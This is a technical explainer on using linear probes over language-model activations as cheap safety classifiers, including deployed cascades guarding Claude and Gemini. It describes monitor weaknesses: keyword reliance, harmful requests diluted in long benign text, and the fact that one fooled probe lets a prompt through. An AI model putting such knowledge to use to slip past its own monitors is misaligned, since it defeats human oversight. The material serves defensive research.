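# Linear probes on model activations as content classifiers when the rules change

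## What a probe is and what it means for rules to change

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Developers of large language models use probes as filters that need little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations as it reads a message. The probe turns them into a score for something like "this is a request for help with a cyberattack". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work on such probes in Google DeepMind's Gemini models.

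Probes were first used to study image-recognition networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a probe to each layer to measure how well that layer's features separated the image classes. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading without influencing the model.

A probe that filters content learns what counts as a violation from the labels on its training texts. Platforms or legislators later revise the rules. These revisions can be of several quite different kinds, and how well the probe still works depends on exactly what changed.

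### From text to activations

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is an activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A 1,000-token message in a model with 80 layers produces 80,000 activations, and whoever builds a probe has to decide which of them to read.

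Most probes read one layer, often near the middle of the stack. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means holding out parts of the training data in turn and checking which layer predicts them best. The chosen layer can vary with the prompts held out. For one 14-billion-parameter model, Tsatsos got anything from layer 27 to layer 45. A single probe can also read all the layers, with their activations joined into one long vector.

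Building a probe also means choosing which token's activation to read. The last token is a natural candidate because its activation can depend on the whole text, and Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used it in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. But the model's training only pushes that activation to be useful for predicting what comes next, which may have little to do with whether the text breaks a rule. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore tried appending a question about whether the text contained harmful biological information, and read the activation at the end of the question. Adding a classification question like this is called prompted probing.

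The alternative to picking a token is pooling, which combines the activations or scores of many tokens into one score for the text. The simplest version is the mean. (For a linear score it makes no difference whether one averages the activations and then scores the average, or scores every token and averages the scores.) The mean works badly when the violation is a small part of a long text. Suppose 20 tokens of a 2,000-token post score +5 and the other 1,980 score −1. The mean is −0.94, and the post looks harmless. Taking the maximum gives +5, but then one stray token can flag a whole document. A moving average sits in between:

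EMA_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·EMA_{t−1}

Here s_t is the score of token t, and the text's score is the highest value the average reaches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used α = 0.5. With that value, the average rises to nearly +5 if the 20 bad tokens are consecutive, but a single bad token after a run of −1s raises it only to +2. Attention pooling learns the weights. A trained vector scores each token for relevance, and the probe classifies the weighted average.

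Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, taking 4,096 numbers per layer, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Prompted probing takes more computation than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the extra question.

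The saving depends on a language model already processing the text, as it does for a chatbot provider. A forum whose members write to each other would have to pay to run a model on every post before it could use the probe, unless a model already processed those posts for another reason.

### Two ways to fit a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. Write h for the activation, pooled or from a single token. The probe has a weight vector w of the same length and an offset b:

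score = w·h + b

The probe flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that one can try to read as a probability. Training adjusts w and b on labelled texts so that this number is high for violations and low for permitted texts, usually with a penalty on large weights. Together, w and b define a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the score is the signed distance from that boundary multiplied by the length of w. Moving h perpendicular to w doesn't change the score, so two texts can have very different activations and still get the same score.

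A difference-of-means probe skips the optimisation. Average the activations of the violating texts, average those of the permitted texts, and subtract:

d = μ₊ − μ₋, score = d·h

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced this as a classifier and called it the "mass-mean probe". It can work with very little data. Sadhu and colleagues computed their direction from ten labelled pairs, although they used more labelled texts to choose the layer and the threshold.

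The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a model represents "offers something for sale" along one direction and "talks about firearms" along another, and the two are not perpendicular. Logistic regression will tilt w to reduce interference from the firearms feature if that helps separate the training examples. The plain difference of means makes no such adjustment. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version, d·Σ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the two classes. Given unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds.

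Neither method gives a threshold that can be reused elsewhere. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that logistic-regression scores centre on zero but raw difference-of-means scores do not, and that thresholds are also not comparable between the training data and other data.

### Scores, thresholds and base rates

This is one reason papers on probes mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violating text scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold.

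A filter can also have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose every violation scores higher than 95% of permitted texts, but the other 5% of permitted texts score higher than every violation. AUROC is then 0.95, yet a threshold that flags only 1% of permitted texts catches no violations. This is why a second measure, TPR at 1% FPR, is also common. It is the share of violations caught (true-positive rate) when the threshold flags 1% of permitted texts (false-positive rate). In practice, the attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, while on the test sets their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR.

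TPR at 1% FPR is a noisy measure. With 500 permitted texts in the test set, the threshold depends on only five of them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues preferred to average TPR over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

Neither measure reveals how many of the flags are correct, because that depends on how common violations are. Take 100,000 texts of which 0.5% violate the rule, and a detector that catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of permitted texts:

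- 500 texts violate the rule, and the detector flags 450 of them.
- 99,500 texts are permitted, and the detector flags 995 of them.
- 450 of the 1,445 flags are correct, or about 31%.

On a test set that is half violations, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct on the real traffic while it still caught 450 violations, it could raise only 50 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

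Balanced test sets are common, and they prevent a model from looking good by flagging everything, which is why Hu (2026) balances the items in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for content moderators. Real traffic can be far less balanced. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of random platform posts, while several language models flagged more than 20% of the same posts. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% in one setting, so even if it caught everything the annotators had flagged, fewer than one in eleven of its flags would match theirs. The same problem occurs in citation checking. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models on that task, finds that about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms when 2% of the citations are bad.

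How bad 31% is depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag blocks the user, 31% is terrible. If it sends the text to a slower but better classifier, 31% may be fine, since that classifier then has to process only 1.4% of the traffic.

Calibration is separate from ranking. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are violations. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the raw score by one fitted constant before converting it to a probability. Hu found that this cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any of their decisions.

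A change of base rate also breaks a probe's calibration. For a probe calibrated on balanced data, an output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the text violates the rule. If only 0.5% of the traffic violates the rule, and the distribution of texts within each class is unchanged, the correct probability is about 2%.

### Five changes to a rule about firearm sales

Here, a rule is one written condition that a text can violate or satisfy. A policy is a set of rules with any exceptions and priorities among them. For example, a forum might have the rule "no offers of firearms for sale" and a probe that its moderators trained on old posts labelled under that rule. The table gives the verdicts on four posts under the original rule and under three revisions, each applied separately.

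| Post | Original rule | Stricter: also no help finding a seller | New category: also no prescription drugs | Exception: licensed dealers may sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. "Selling my late father's shotgun, $300, local pickup" | banned | banned | banned | banned |
| B. "Does any shop near here have this shotgun in stock? Please tell me where" (and a reply with an address) | allowed | banned | allowed | allowed |
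| C. "Licensed dealer, number on my profile. Shotgun, $300, local pickup" | banned | banned | banned | allowed |
| D. "Two boxes of leftover painkillers, $40" | allowed | allowed | banned | allowed |

A new source of text doesn't change any verdict in the table. Suppose the forum opens a live chat where people write "wts 12ga 300 obo". The rule and the right answer stay the same, but the wording, and therefore the activations, may look nothing like those of the training posts.

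Tightening the rule changes the verdict on B. If the probe already scores posts like B above ordinary chatter and below outright offers, the moderators can enforce the new rule by lowering the threshold. If B scores the same as any other shopping question, no threshold will separate them. Similarly, if the rule is loosened, raising the threshold works only if the probe scores the newly allowed posts below the ones that are still banned.

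When the rules add a new category, D becomes a violation. Any painkiller offers in the old training data were labeled as permitted. A probe that had learned to detect something broad, like illicit trade in general, might flag D anyway, but one that had learned to detect talk of guns would not.

The exception reverses the label on C, which offers the same gun at the same price as A. The moderators now need the probe to separate two posts that it was trained to treat alike. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of policies with interacting rules, pairs exceptions with conditional rules, which instead turn an acceptable text into a violation when some circumstance holds. For example, a forum might allow discussion of shipping firearms but require a legal warning whenever the buyer lives abroad.

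The last change is a rule written after training and supplied at run time. For example, moderators might write "no arranging swaps of firearm parts" and want it enforced on the next post. After any of the other changes, they could, given time, label new posts and refit the probe. Here they have no labels and no time to collect them, so the detector has to take the rule itself as an input.

Fixed-topic classification means deciding whether a text belongs to a category that was defined when the classifier was trained, so the verdict depends only on the text. In rule-following classification, the verdict also depends on a rule, which may be new. For example, Post C has no correct label until someone specifies which column of the table applies.

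### Which detectors receive the rule

The main alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model trained to judge whether text is allowed. One of the two guard designs, the fixed-taxonomy guard, sorts text into risk categories that its developers chose before training. Zhang and colleagues list Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as examples. Such a guard might have a category for weapons, but that category doesn't account for a particular forum's rule that licensed dealers may sell them.

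A policy-conditioned guard receives the written policy together with the text. ShieldLM, DynaGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard work this way, and so does a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt. Moderators can change the rules by editing the policy, but a second model must process the policy along with every text.

An ordinary probe is a fixed-taxonomy detector. The forum's rule affects it only through the training labels, and w, b and the threshold stay fixed after training. Putting the written rule into the prompt before reading the activations makes h depend on the rule as well as the post. But a detector can receive a rule and still give the same verdict whichever rule it is supposed to apply. Sadhu and colleagues call this failure rule blindness.

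## What a fixed probe can and cannot do in principle

Suppose the forum's moderators have an ordinary probe and two versions of a rule, and 8% of posts break one version but not the other. The probe classifies each post the same way whichever version applies, so it is wrong about each of those posts under exactly one version. Its error rates under the two versions therefore add up to at least 8% and average at least 4%.

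Write f(x) for the probe's verdict on post x, y₁(x) and y₂(x) for the correct verdicts under the two rules, and d for the share of posts on which y₁ and y₂ differ:

err₁ + err₂ = d + 2·P(y₁ = y₂ ≠ f) ≥ d

The middle term covers posts where the rules agree and the probe is wrong, which count as errors under both rules. If the rules disagree on 8% of posts (d = 8%), a probe with a 1% error rate under the old rule has an error rate of at least 7% under the new one. The argument doesn't assume the probe is linear, so it also holds for a guard model with billions of parameters, however much data it was trained on, if it never receives the rule.

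*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with d = 100%. Two sets of points lie on a line, far enough apart that one classifier can label both perfectly. The sets are then shifted so that they coincide, with opposite labels at every point. Any classifier is now wrong on exactly one of the two sets at each point, so its error rates on the two sets sum to 1. The shift removed the information about which labelling applied, and a probe that never receives the rule lacks the same information.

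The standard bound in this field, which Zhao and colleagues take from Ben-David and others, limits the error on new data. Apart from a correction for finite samples, it is the sum of three terms: the error on the old data, a measure of how different the inputs are, and λ*, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on both. If only the rule changes, the second term is zero because the inputs are the same, but λ* is at least d. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a high λ* a "concept-shift or shared-rule failure" and notes that making the two sets of inputs look more alike cannot repair it.

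A probe can fail badly even when d is small, because d is a share of all posts. If 500 of 100,000 posts offer firearms for sale, and 100 of those posts are from licensed dealers, the exception for dealers changes 0.1% of verdicts. A probe that was perfect under the old rule is still 99.9% accurate under the new one, but a fifth of its flags are wrong.

### What a new threshold can absorb

The moderators can partly get around the bound by using a different threshold for each rule, since the probe's verdicts can then differ between rules. But changing the threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks the posts, so it handles a revision without error only if every post the new rule bans scores above every post it allows.

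*A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (Scott, 2018) shows that the old score stays optimal if a post's probability of violating the new rule, given its features, is a strictly increasing function of its probability of violating the old one. The best detector for the new rule is then the old probability with a new threshold, where "best" means catching the most violations while flagging at most a fixed share of posts. Moderators can set this threshold without new labels. If they can review 1% of posts, they choose the threshold that flags 1%.

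An exception breaks this condition. Post A, from a private seller, and post C, from a licensed dealer, both had a probability near 1 under the old rule. Under the new rule, A's probability stays near 1 and C's drops to near 0, but no function can map one input to two outputs. If dealers' posts and private sellers' posts have the same distribution of scores, a threshold high enough to release 90% of the dealers' posts also releases 90% of the private sellers' posts.

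The condition can fail even when the new rule is stricter. It fails if the annotators applied the old rule perfectly, because post B (help finding a seller) and ordinary chatter then both had a violation probability of 0. A probe may still score B higher than chatter, perhaps because B mentions shotguns and shops, but its training didn't require this. Labels with some gradation would help, for example if the annotators had occasionally flagged posts like B.

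*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change on guard models. It sorted texts into five levels of severity and defined strict, moderate and loose regimes as cut-offs on that scale. Even with a separate threshold tuned for each regime, the F1 score of Qwen3Guard on user prompts fell by 19.2% from the strict regime to the loose one. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of violations caught.) Some of this fall occurs because half the texts are violations in the strict regime but only a quarter are in the loose one. A detector that catches 90% of violations and flags 10% of permitted texts in both regimes would go from an F1 of 0.90 to 0.82. The change in the share of violations probably doesn't explain the whole fall, and the rest suggests that a score trained on yes-or-no labels orders texts by severity only roughly.

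### Four cells that an additive score cannot classify

The obvious next step is to give the detector the rule. Take two rules about customer records, and two reports of when a company deleted them:

| Rule | "We deleted the records after 400 days" | "We deleted the records after 30 days" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Delete records within 90 days" | violation | permitted |
| "Keep records at least 90 days" | permitted | violation |

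Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark from 200 sets of four rule-text pairs. Within each set, each rule and each text appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the label.

Suppose the activation is a sum of a part that depends only on the rule r and a part that depends only on the text x:

h(r, x) = u(r) + v(x)

A linear score on this activation is also a sum. Call it A(r) + B(x), with the offset b absorbed into either term. The scores of the two violations add up to

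[A(delete) + B(400)] + [A(keep) + B(30)]

and the scores of the two permitted cells add up to

[A(delete) + B(30)] + [A(keep) + B(400)]

The two totals contain the same four terms, so they are equal. But if a threshold t classified every cell correctly, the first total would be above 2t and the second would be at most 2t. So no choice of weights and threshold classifies all four cells correctly.

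The AUROC within the four cells is exactly 0.5, whatever the weights are. If a = A(delete) − A(keep) and c = B(400) − B(30), subtracting each permitted cell's score from each violation's score gives c, a, −a and −c. Each positive difference is matched by a negative one, and AUROC counts ties as half.

An additive detector can still reach 75% accuracy. With A(delete) = B(400) = 1 and A(keep) = B(30) = 0, the top row of the table scores 2 and 1, and the bottom row scores 1 and 0. A threshold of 1.5 misses only the violation in the bottom row. It is therefore safer to count a set as solved only if all four verdicts are correct. Pooled AUROC is also harder to interpret than AUROC within a set, because an additive detector's pooled AUROC can differ from 0.5 when the sets have different average scores.

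In an additive score, A(r) raises or lowers every text's score by the same amount, so the rule only shifts the threshold and the order of the texts stays the same. That is enough for rules that differ in strictness along one scale. But the two rules about records need opposite orders, because 400 days is worse under one and better under the other.

This additive form arises when someone runs the rule and the text through a model separately and gives both vectors to a linear classifier. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) makes the same point about classifiers that combine images and text. Hessel and Lee generated pairs of vectors and labeled each pair by whether its dot product was positive, so neither vector alone predicted the label. A linear model on the joined vectors got 52.8% right, compared with 50% for guessing. On seven real image-and-text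 tasks that nobody had balanced this way, replacing a model's predictions with their closest additive approximation often reduced accuracy little or not at all. A detector can therefore do well on an ordinary test that includes the rule without using any interaction between the rule and the text.

### When the model has already made the comparison

A model that processes the rule and the text together doesn't have to produce a sum. Its attention layers let a token's activation draw on earlier tokens, so the model may work out whether the text breaks the rule before the probe reads anything. Suppose it does, and stores the result along a direction g:

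h(r, x) = u(r) + v(x) + m(r, x)·g

where m is +1 for a violation and −1 otherwise. Now choose weights w perpendicular to both u(delete) − u(keep) and v(400) − v(30), but not to g. With the sign of w chosen so that w·g is positive, every violation scores a constant plus w·g and every permitted cell scores the same constant minus w·g. The probe gets all four right. Such a w exists unless g is itself a combination of those two differences.

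Feature directions don't need to be perpendicular for a linear probe to work. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where a model stores a feature along a direction, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover the feature. In its example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a probe for "cat" still works perfectly because the probe's direction is perpendicular to the "happy" direction.

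Whether a probe can follow rules then depends on an empirical question, which is whether the model computes the match and stores the result along the same direction for rules the probe has never encountered. A useful test has to hold out whole rules, because a probe can fit its training examples even if the model does neither. A linear classifier on n numbers can fit any labelling of n + 1 points, barring coincidences such as three points on a line. Sadhu and colleagues' benchmark has 800 examples, and the smallest model they used has 2,048 numbers per activation, so a probe could fit random labels on all of them.

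The pattern in the table is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. There is mixed evidence that models store more combinations like this than they obviously need. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that directions for the XOR of two features are common in language models. But in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a commenter who tried a similar experiment on another model reported, with low confidence, above 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. A probe that detects "at least one of the two" would also get 75% on the XOR if all four combinations were equally common.

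Training may also fail to find a direction that a probe could read. In the small network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, a linear readout can recover both a single feature and an XOR, but the largest coefficient is 4 for the feature and about 13 for the XOR. The usual penalty on large weights therefore favours the single feature if both fit the training data. Similarly, if "sounds like a violation" predicts most of the training labels, a probe would probably learn that instead of whether the text matches the rule, even if it could read the match from the activations.

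### Why the order of rule and text matters

Most current language models read from left to right, so later tokens can't change an activation. In the terms of *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026), the matrix of attention weights is lower-triangular. This determines what a probe can read at each position:

| Order of the prompt | Activations on rule tokens can depend on | Activations on text tokens can depend on |
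| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule, then text | the rule only | both |
| Text, then rule | both | the text only |
| Text, rule, text again | both | the text only (first copy), both (second copy) |

If the text comes before the rule and the probe averages over the text's tokens, the activations are identical whichever rule follows. The disagreement bound therefore still applies, even though the prompt contains the rule. Probing a token after the rule avoids this problem, as does repeating the text after the rule and probing the second copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) introduced the repetition method to let the activations of early words reflect later ones.

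Putting the passage before the category saves computation. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a template for prompted probing that does this. The model processes the passage once, then reuses that pass for a short question about each category. It can do so because the passage's activations don't depend on the category.

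At a token after both parts, the model can compare them, but it doesn't necessarily do so. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 left-to-right models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy was 14.72 percentage points higher when the passage came before the question and answer options than when it came last. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage, even though the position that produced the answer could draw on the whole prompt. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points. In models whose tokens can also draw on later ones, the gap was 0.02 points. Ok and Lee attribute the larger gap in left-to-right models to computing the options' activations before the passage arrived, which left the whole comparison to the final step.

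A probe that receives the text before the rule may have the same problem. Putting the rule first isn't guaranteed to work either, but it lets the model compare the text with the rule at every token of the text. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a related effect in a model that answers questions about images. With the question last, blocking the answer position's direct attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. With the question first, the same block didn't lower accuracy, but blocking attention to the image lowered it by 9.6 points. This fits the idea that the image's activations already contained the relevant information from the question.

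The order of the rule and the case also affects a probe that doesn't use the rule. The AUROC of Sadhu and colleagues' direction, which is applied to the last token's activations, fell from about 0.95 to 0.668 when the input ended with the rule instead of the case.

### Small nonlinear probes

The four-cell proof doesn't apply to a probe with one small hidden layer. Suppose the activation is purely additive and has two coordinates, p and q. The coordinate p is +1 for "delete" and −1 for "keep", and q is +1 for 400 days and −1 for 30 days. The score |p + q| − 1 is then +1 for both violations and −1 for both permitted cells, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. On Hessel and Lee's dot-product task, where the linear model performed close to chance, a small neural network reached 99.0%.

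The proof also applies to attention pooling, which is nonlinear too, if the probe has a single set of attention weights and the model encoded the rule and the text separately. Let eᵢ be the positive weight of token i before normalisation, and sᵢ its score. The probe flags the text when Σeᵢsᵢ / Σeᵢ > t, which is the same as Σeᵢ(sᵢ − t) > 0. This sum over tokens splits into a rule part and a text part, so the probe again cannot classify all four cells correctly. The proof doesn't extend to probes that add up several attention heads, because a sum of several such ratios doesn't split this way.

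It is still unknown whether a small nonlinear probe can learn a comparison that carries over to new rules. Hessel and Lee's network was trained on 4,000 examples of one fixed operation. A probe for written rules would have to find the relevant condition in each rule, find the matching fact in the text and compare them, unless the language model had already done most of that. Labels on old rules don't determine the answer for new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a proof that two problems can agree on everything in the training data and disagree everywhere the data doesn't cover. Sadhu and colleagues refit small nonlinear probes on their crossed benchmark and got only a weak signal, but they tested only a few models, and a larger model might do more of the comparison before the probe reads its activations.

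## Accuracy on fixed topics, in tests and in deployed systems

A probe doesn't need the rule as an input if the rule never changes. When annotators label the training and test texts under one definition, a small classifier only has to learn to apply that definition from the activations. Probes can do this for several kinds of harmful request, well enough that Google DeepMind uses them in Gemini and Anthropic has run one on live Claude traffic.

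### How large a model a probe can replace

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes on one topic, requests for information about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them such requests and half harmless. Claude models wrote the prompts from a constitution, a document that sets out permitted and restricted content. The probes read the activations of a large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the separate classifiers were smaller models from the same family, fine-tuned for the task.

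The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Some were dangerous questions rewritten in ways that the training data didn't include, and others came from people trying to get past earlier classifiers. Many of the harmless prompts looked harmful, so false alarms were more common than they would be in ordinary traffic.

| Detector | Cost, as % of running the guarded model | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
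| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1 | below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1 | between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an appended question | 3 | between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Guarded model with a retrained copy of its last layer | 4.25 | similar to a classifier costing 25% |

Some of these compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential, but the ranking is still informative. The mean probe and the moving-average probe are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. Because of that difference, the mean probe performs worse than the smallest classifier, while the moving-average probe performs better than a classifier that uses 2% of the guarded model's compute.

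The retrained layer did worse on held-out synthetic prompts than fully fine-tuned models that matched it on the test set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think building on a larger model helped the retrained layer generalise to unfamiliar prompts. If so, a developer who picked a detector by its score on synthetic validation data would undervalue those that reuse a large model.

They also used the probe as the first stage of a pair. The probe passes low-scoring prompts and sends the rest to an expensive classifier, so the cost per harmless prompt is

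cost = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe sends on. If the probe costs 0.1% of the guarded model, the second classifier costs as much as the guarded model and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. In the experiment this arrangement cut the cost by more than a factor of 10 without a significant loss of performance. It sometimes did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, because a harmless prompt had to fool both stages to cause a false alarm. The drawback is that a harmful prompt only has to fool the probe.

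### Probe designs on two public datasets

Anthropic's data are private, but two other groups have compared probes on public datasets. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) uses ToxicChat, which has about 10,000 labelled prompts from real chatbot users, and WildGuardMix, which has nearly 90,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm. Its probes read every layer of a frozen Llama-3.2-3B. Each probe combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, combines these layer vectors into a single vector, and applies a linear classifier to it.

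The probes combined activations in one of three ways. Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum of each activation dimension. Scoring attention learns a weight for each token and layer. It limits relevance scores to between −1 and 1 before exponentiating them, so one token can have at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. Multi-head attention, the most complex of the three, updates each token's vector with information from the others before the probe pools them.

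| Detector | Trained parameters | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on WildGuardMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 |
| Scoring attention | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| ToxicChat-T5, a separate classifier | 780 million | 82.2 | – |
| WildGuard, a separate guard model | 7 billion | – | 88.9 |

When Meyoyan and Del Corro repeated the test with two larger models, the three designs ranked in the same order on ToxicChat. But the best design is hardly a linear probe, and it has more than 10,000 times as many trained parameters as direct pooling.

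Running WildGuard before the chatbot is also slower and uses more memory. Processing a prompt and generating one token took 26 milliseconds without any filter, 30 with direct pooling, 40 with multi-head attention and 100 with WildGuard, which raised peak memory use from 6.5 to about 21 gigabytes. These delays would be a much smaller fraction of the total time for a reply of several hundred tokens, so an operator may care more about saving memory than saving time.

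Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tried a different extension, the truncated polynomial classifier. It starts from an ordinary linear probe on the mean activation z and adds higher powers:

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ·(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction and each λₖᵣ a learned coefficient. The squared terms let the score depend on pairs of numbers in the activation, the cubed terms on triples, and so on. Training fits the linear part first, then fits each higher power in turn with the lower ones frozen. The classifier can therefore stop after any power, deciding a clear case with the linear probe alone and computing higher terms only while the estimated probability stays near one half.

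On WildGuardMix, the full polynomial had a higher F1 than the linear probe for all four models that Oldfield and colleagues tested, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The linear probe did nearly as well on most of the dataset, but some kinds of harm showed a larger gap. With Gemma 3 27B, the polynomial's accuracy was almost 10 points higher on requests involving individuals' private information and on those involving stereotypes and discrimination. Simple probes scored about the same in the two studies, with 83.2 for Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 82.8 for direct pooling.

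The choice of held-out texts affected the score far more than whether the probe was linear or polynomial. Oldfield and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the training data for validation, and the linear probe on Gemma scored 97.8 on it. On the same dataset's official test set, the probe scored 88.0, almost 10 points lower. The polynomial probe gained only 0.8 points over the linear one. A random split can therefore inflate a probe's score substantially, though these figures don't separate the effect of harder texts from that of differences in labelling.

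Oldfield and colleagues also compared their probes with language models acting as judges. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters reached an F1 of 86.9, against 86.6 for GPT-4o mini, 83.2 for Claude 3 Haiku and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters). The comparison is uneven, as they acknowledge, because the probe was trained on tens of thousands of examples labelled by WildGuardMix's own standard, while the general-purpose models received only a short description of unsafe requests.

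Part of the probe's score therefore comes from fitting one dataset's definition, which can cause errors under another definition. On ToxicChat, the nonlinear probes of Oldfield and colleagues flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which the dataset's annotators had allowed. Meyoyan and Del Corro write that probes "cannot adapt without retraining" and that a dedicated guard model may still be necessary where new kinds of harm appear.

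### High-stakes conversations

Requests for bioweapons are a fairly narrow topic. McKenzie and colleagues chose a much vaguer one, conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. Examples include a question about medical treatment and a complaint about a dangerous construction site.

The researchers trained probes on synthetic messages and tested them on six existing datasets, which included medical records, conversations about mental health, and tasks in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o invented situations, then wrote training messages about each in varied tones, lengths and languages. The researchers discarded messages that a classifier using only word counts could identify too easily, since a probe might otherwise have learned to treat words like "minor" as signs of low stakes.

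The probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the test datasets. They did about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. The pooling method again affected accuracy. Probes that used every token did best, and the probe that used only the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on details spread throughout it.

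At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught only 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter, with a much higher false-positive rate.

In their version of the two-stage system, the language model checks the texts whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the system averages its scores with the probe's. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well checking 40% of texts this way as it did checking all of them. Combining the scores also helped when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

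The probe partly tracks words associated with danger, even though the researchers removed the most obvious word cues from its training data. For example, it classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also gave too low a score to a harmful request at the end of a message about a holiday in Barcelona.

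The test texts differ a lot from the training texts, but GPT-4o labelled both using the same definition, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded every text it rated from 4 to 7, and human annotators mostly agreed with the remaining labels. The discarded texts are the ones whose labels would change if someone made the definition stricter or looser. An AUROC of 0.91 on texts rated 1 to 3 or 8 to 10 gives no direct evidence about whether the probe ranks a 6 above a 5.

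Training on labelled examples from the test datasets improved the probe further. Just 32 examples were enough to make a noticeable difference, and with more, the probe outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted as a judge. These examples were labelled using the same definition of "high-stakes" as the synthetic ones, so the probe mainly learned from them what high-stakes messages look like in a particular setting.

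### A probe as the first stage at Anthropic

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a probe to decide which conversations deserve a more expensive check. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It classifies an exchange, meaning the user's prompt together with the reply so far, and works as follows:

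1. As the model processes each token, a linear probe scores the activations from all its layers.
2. A moving average smooths the scores.
3. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
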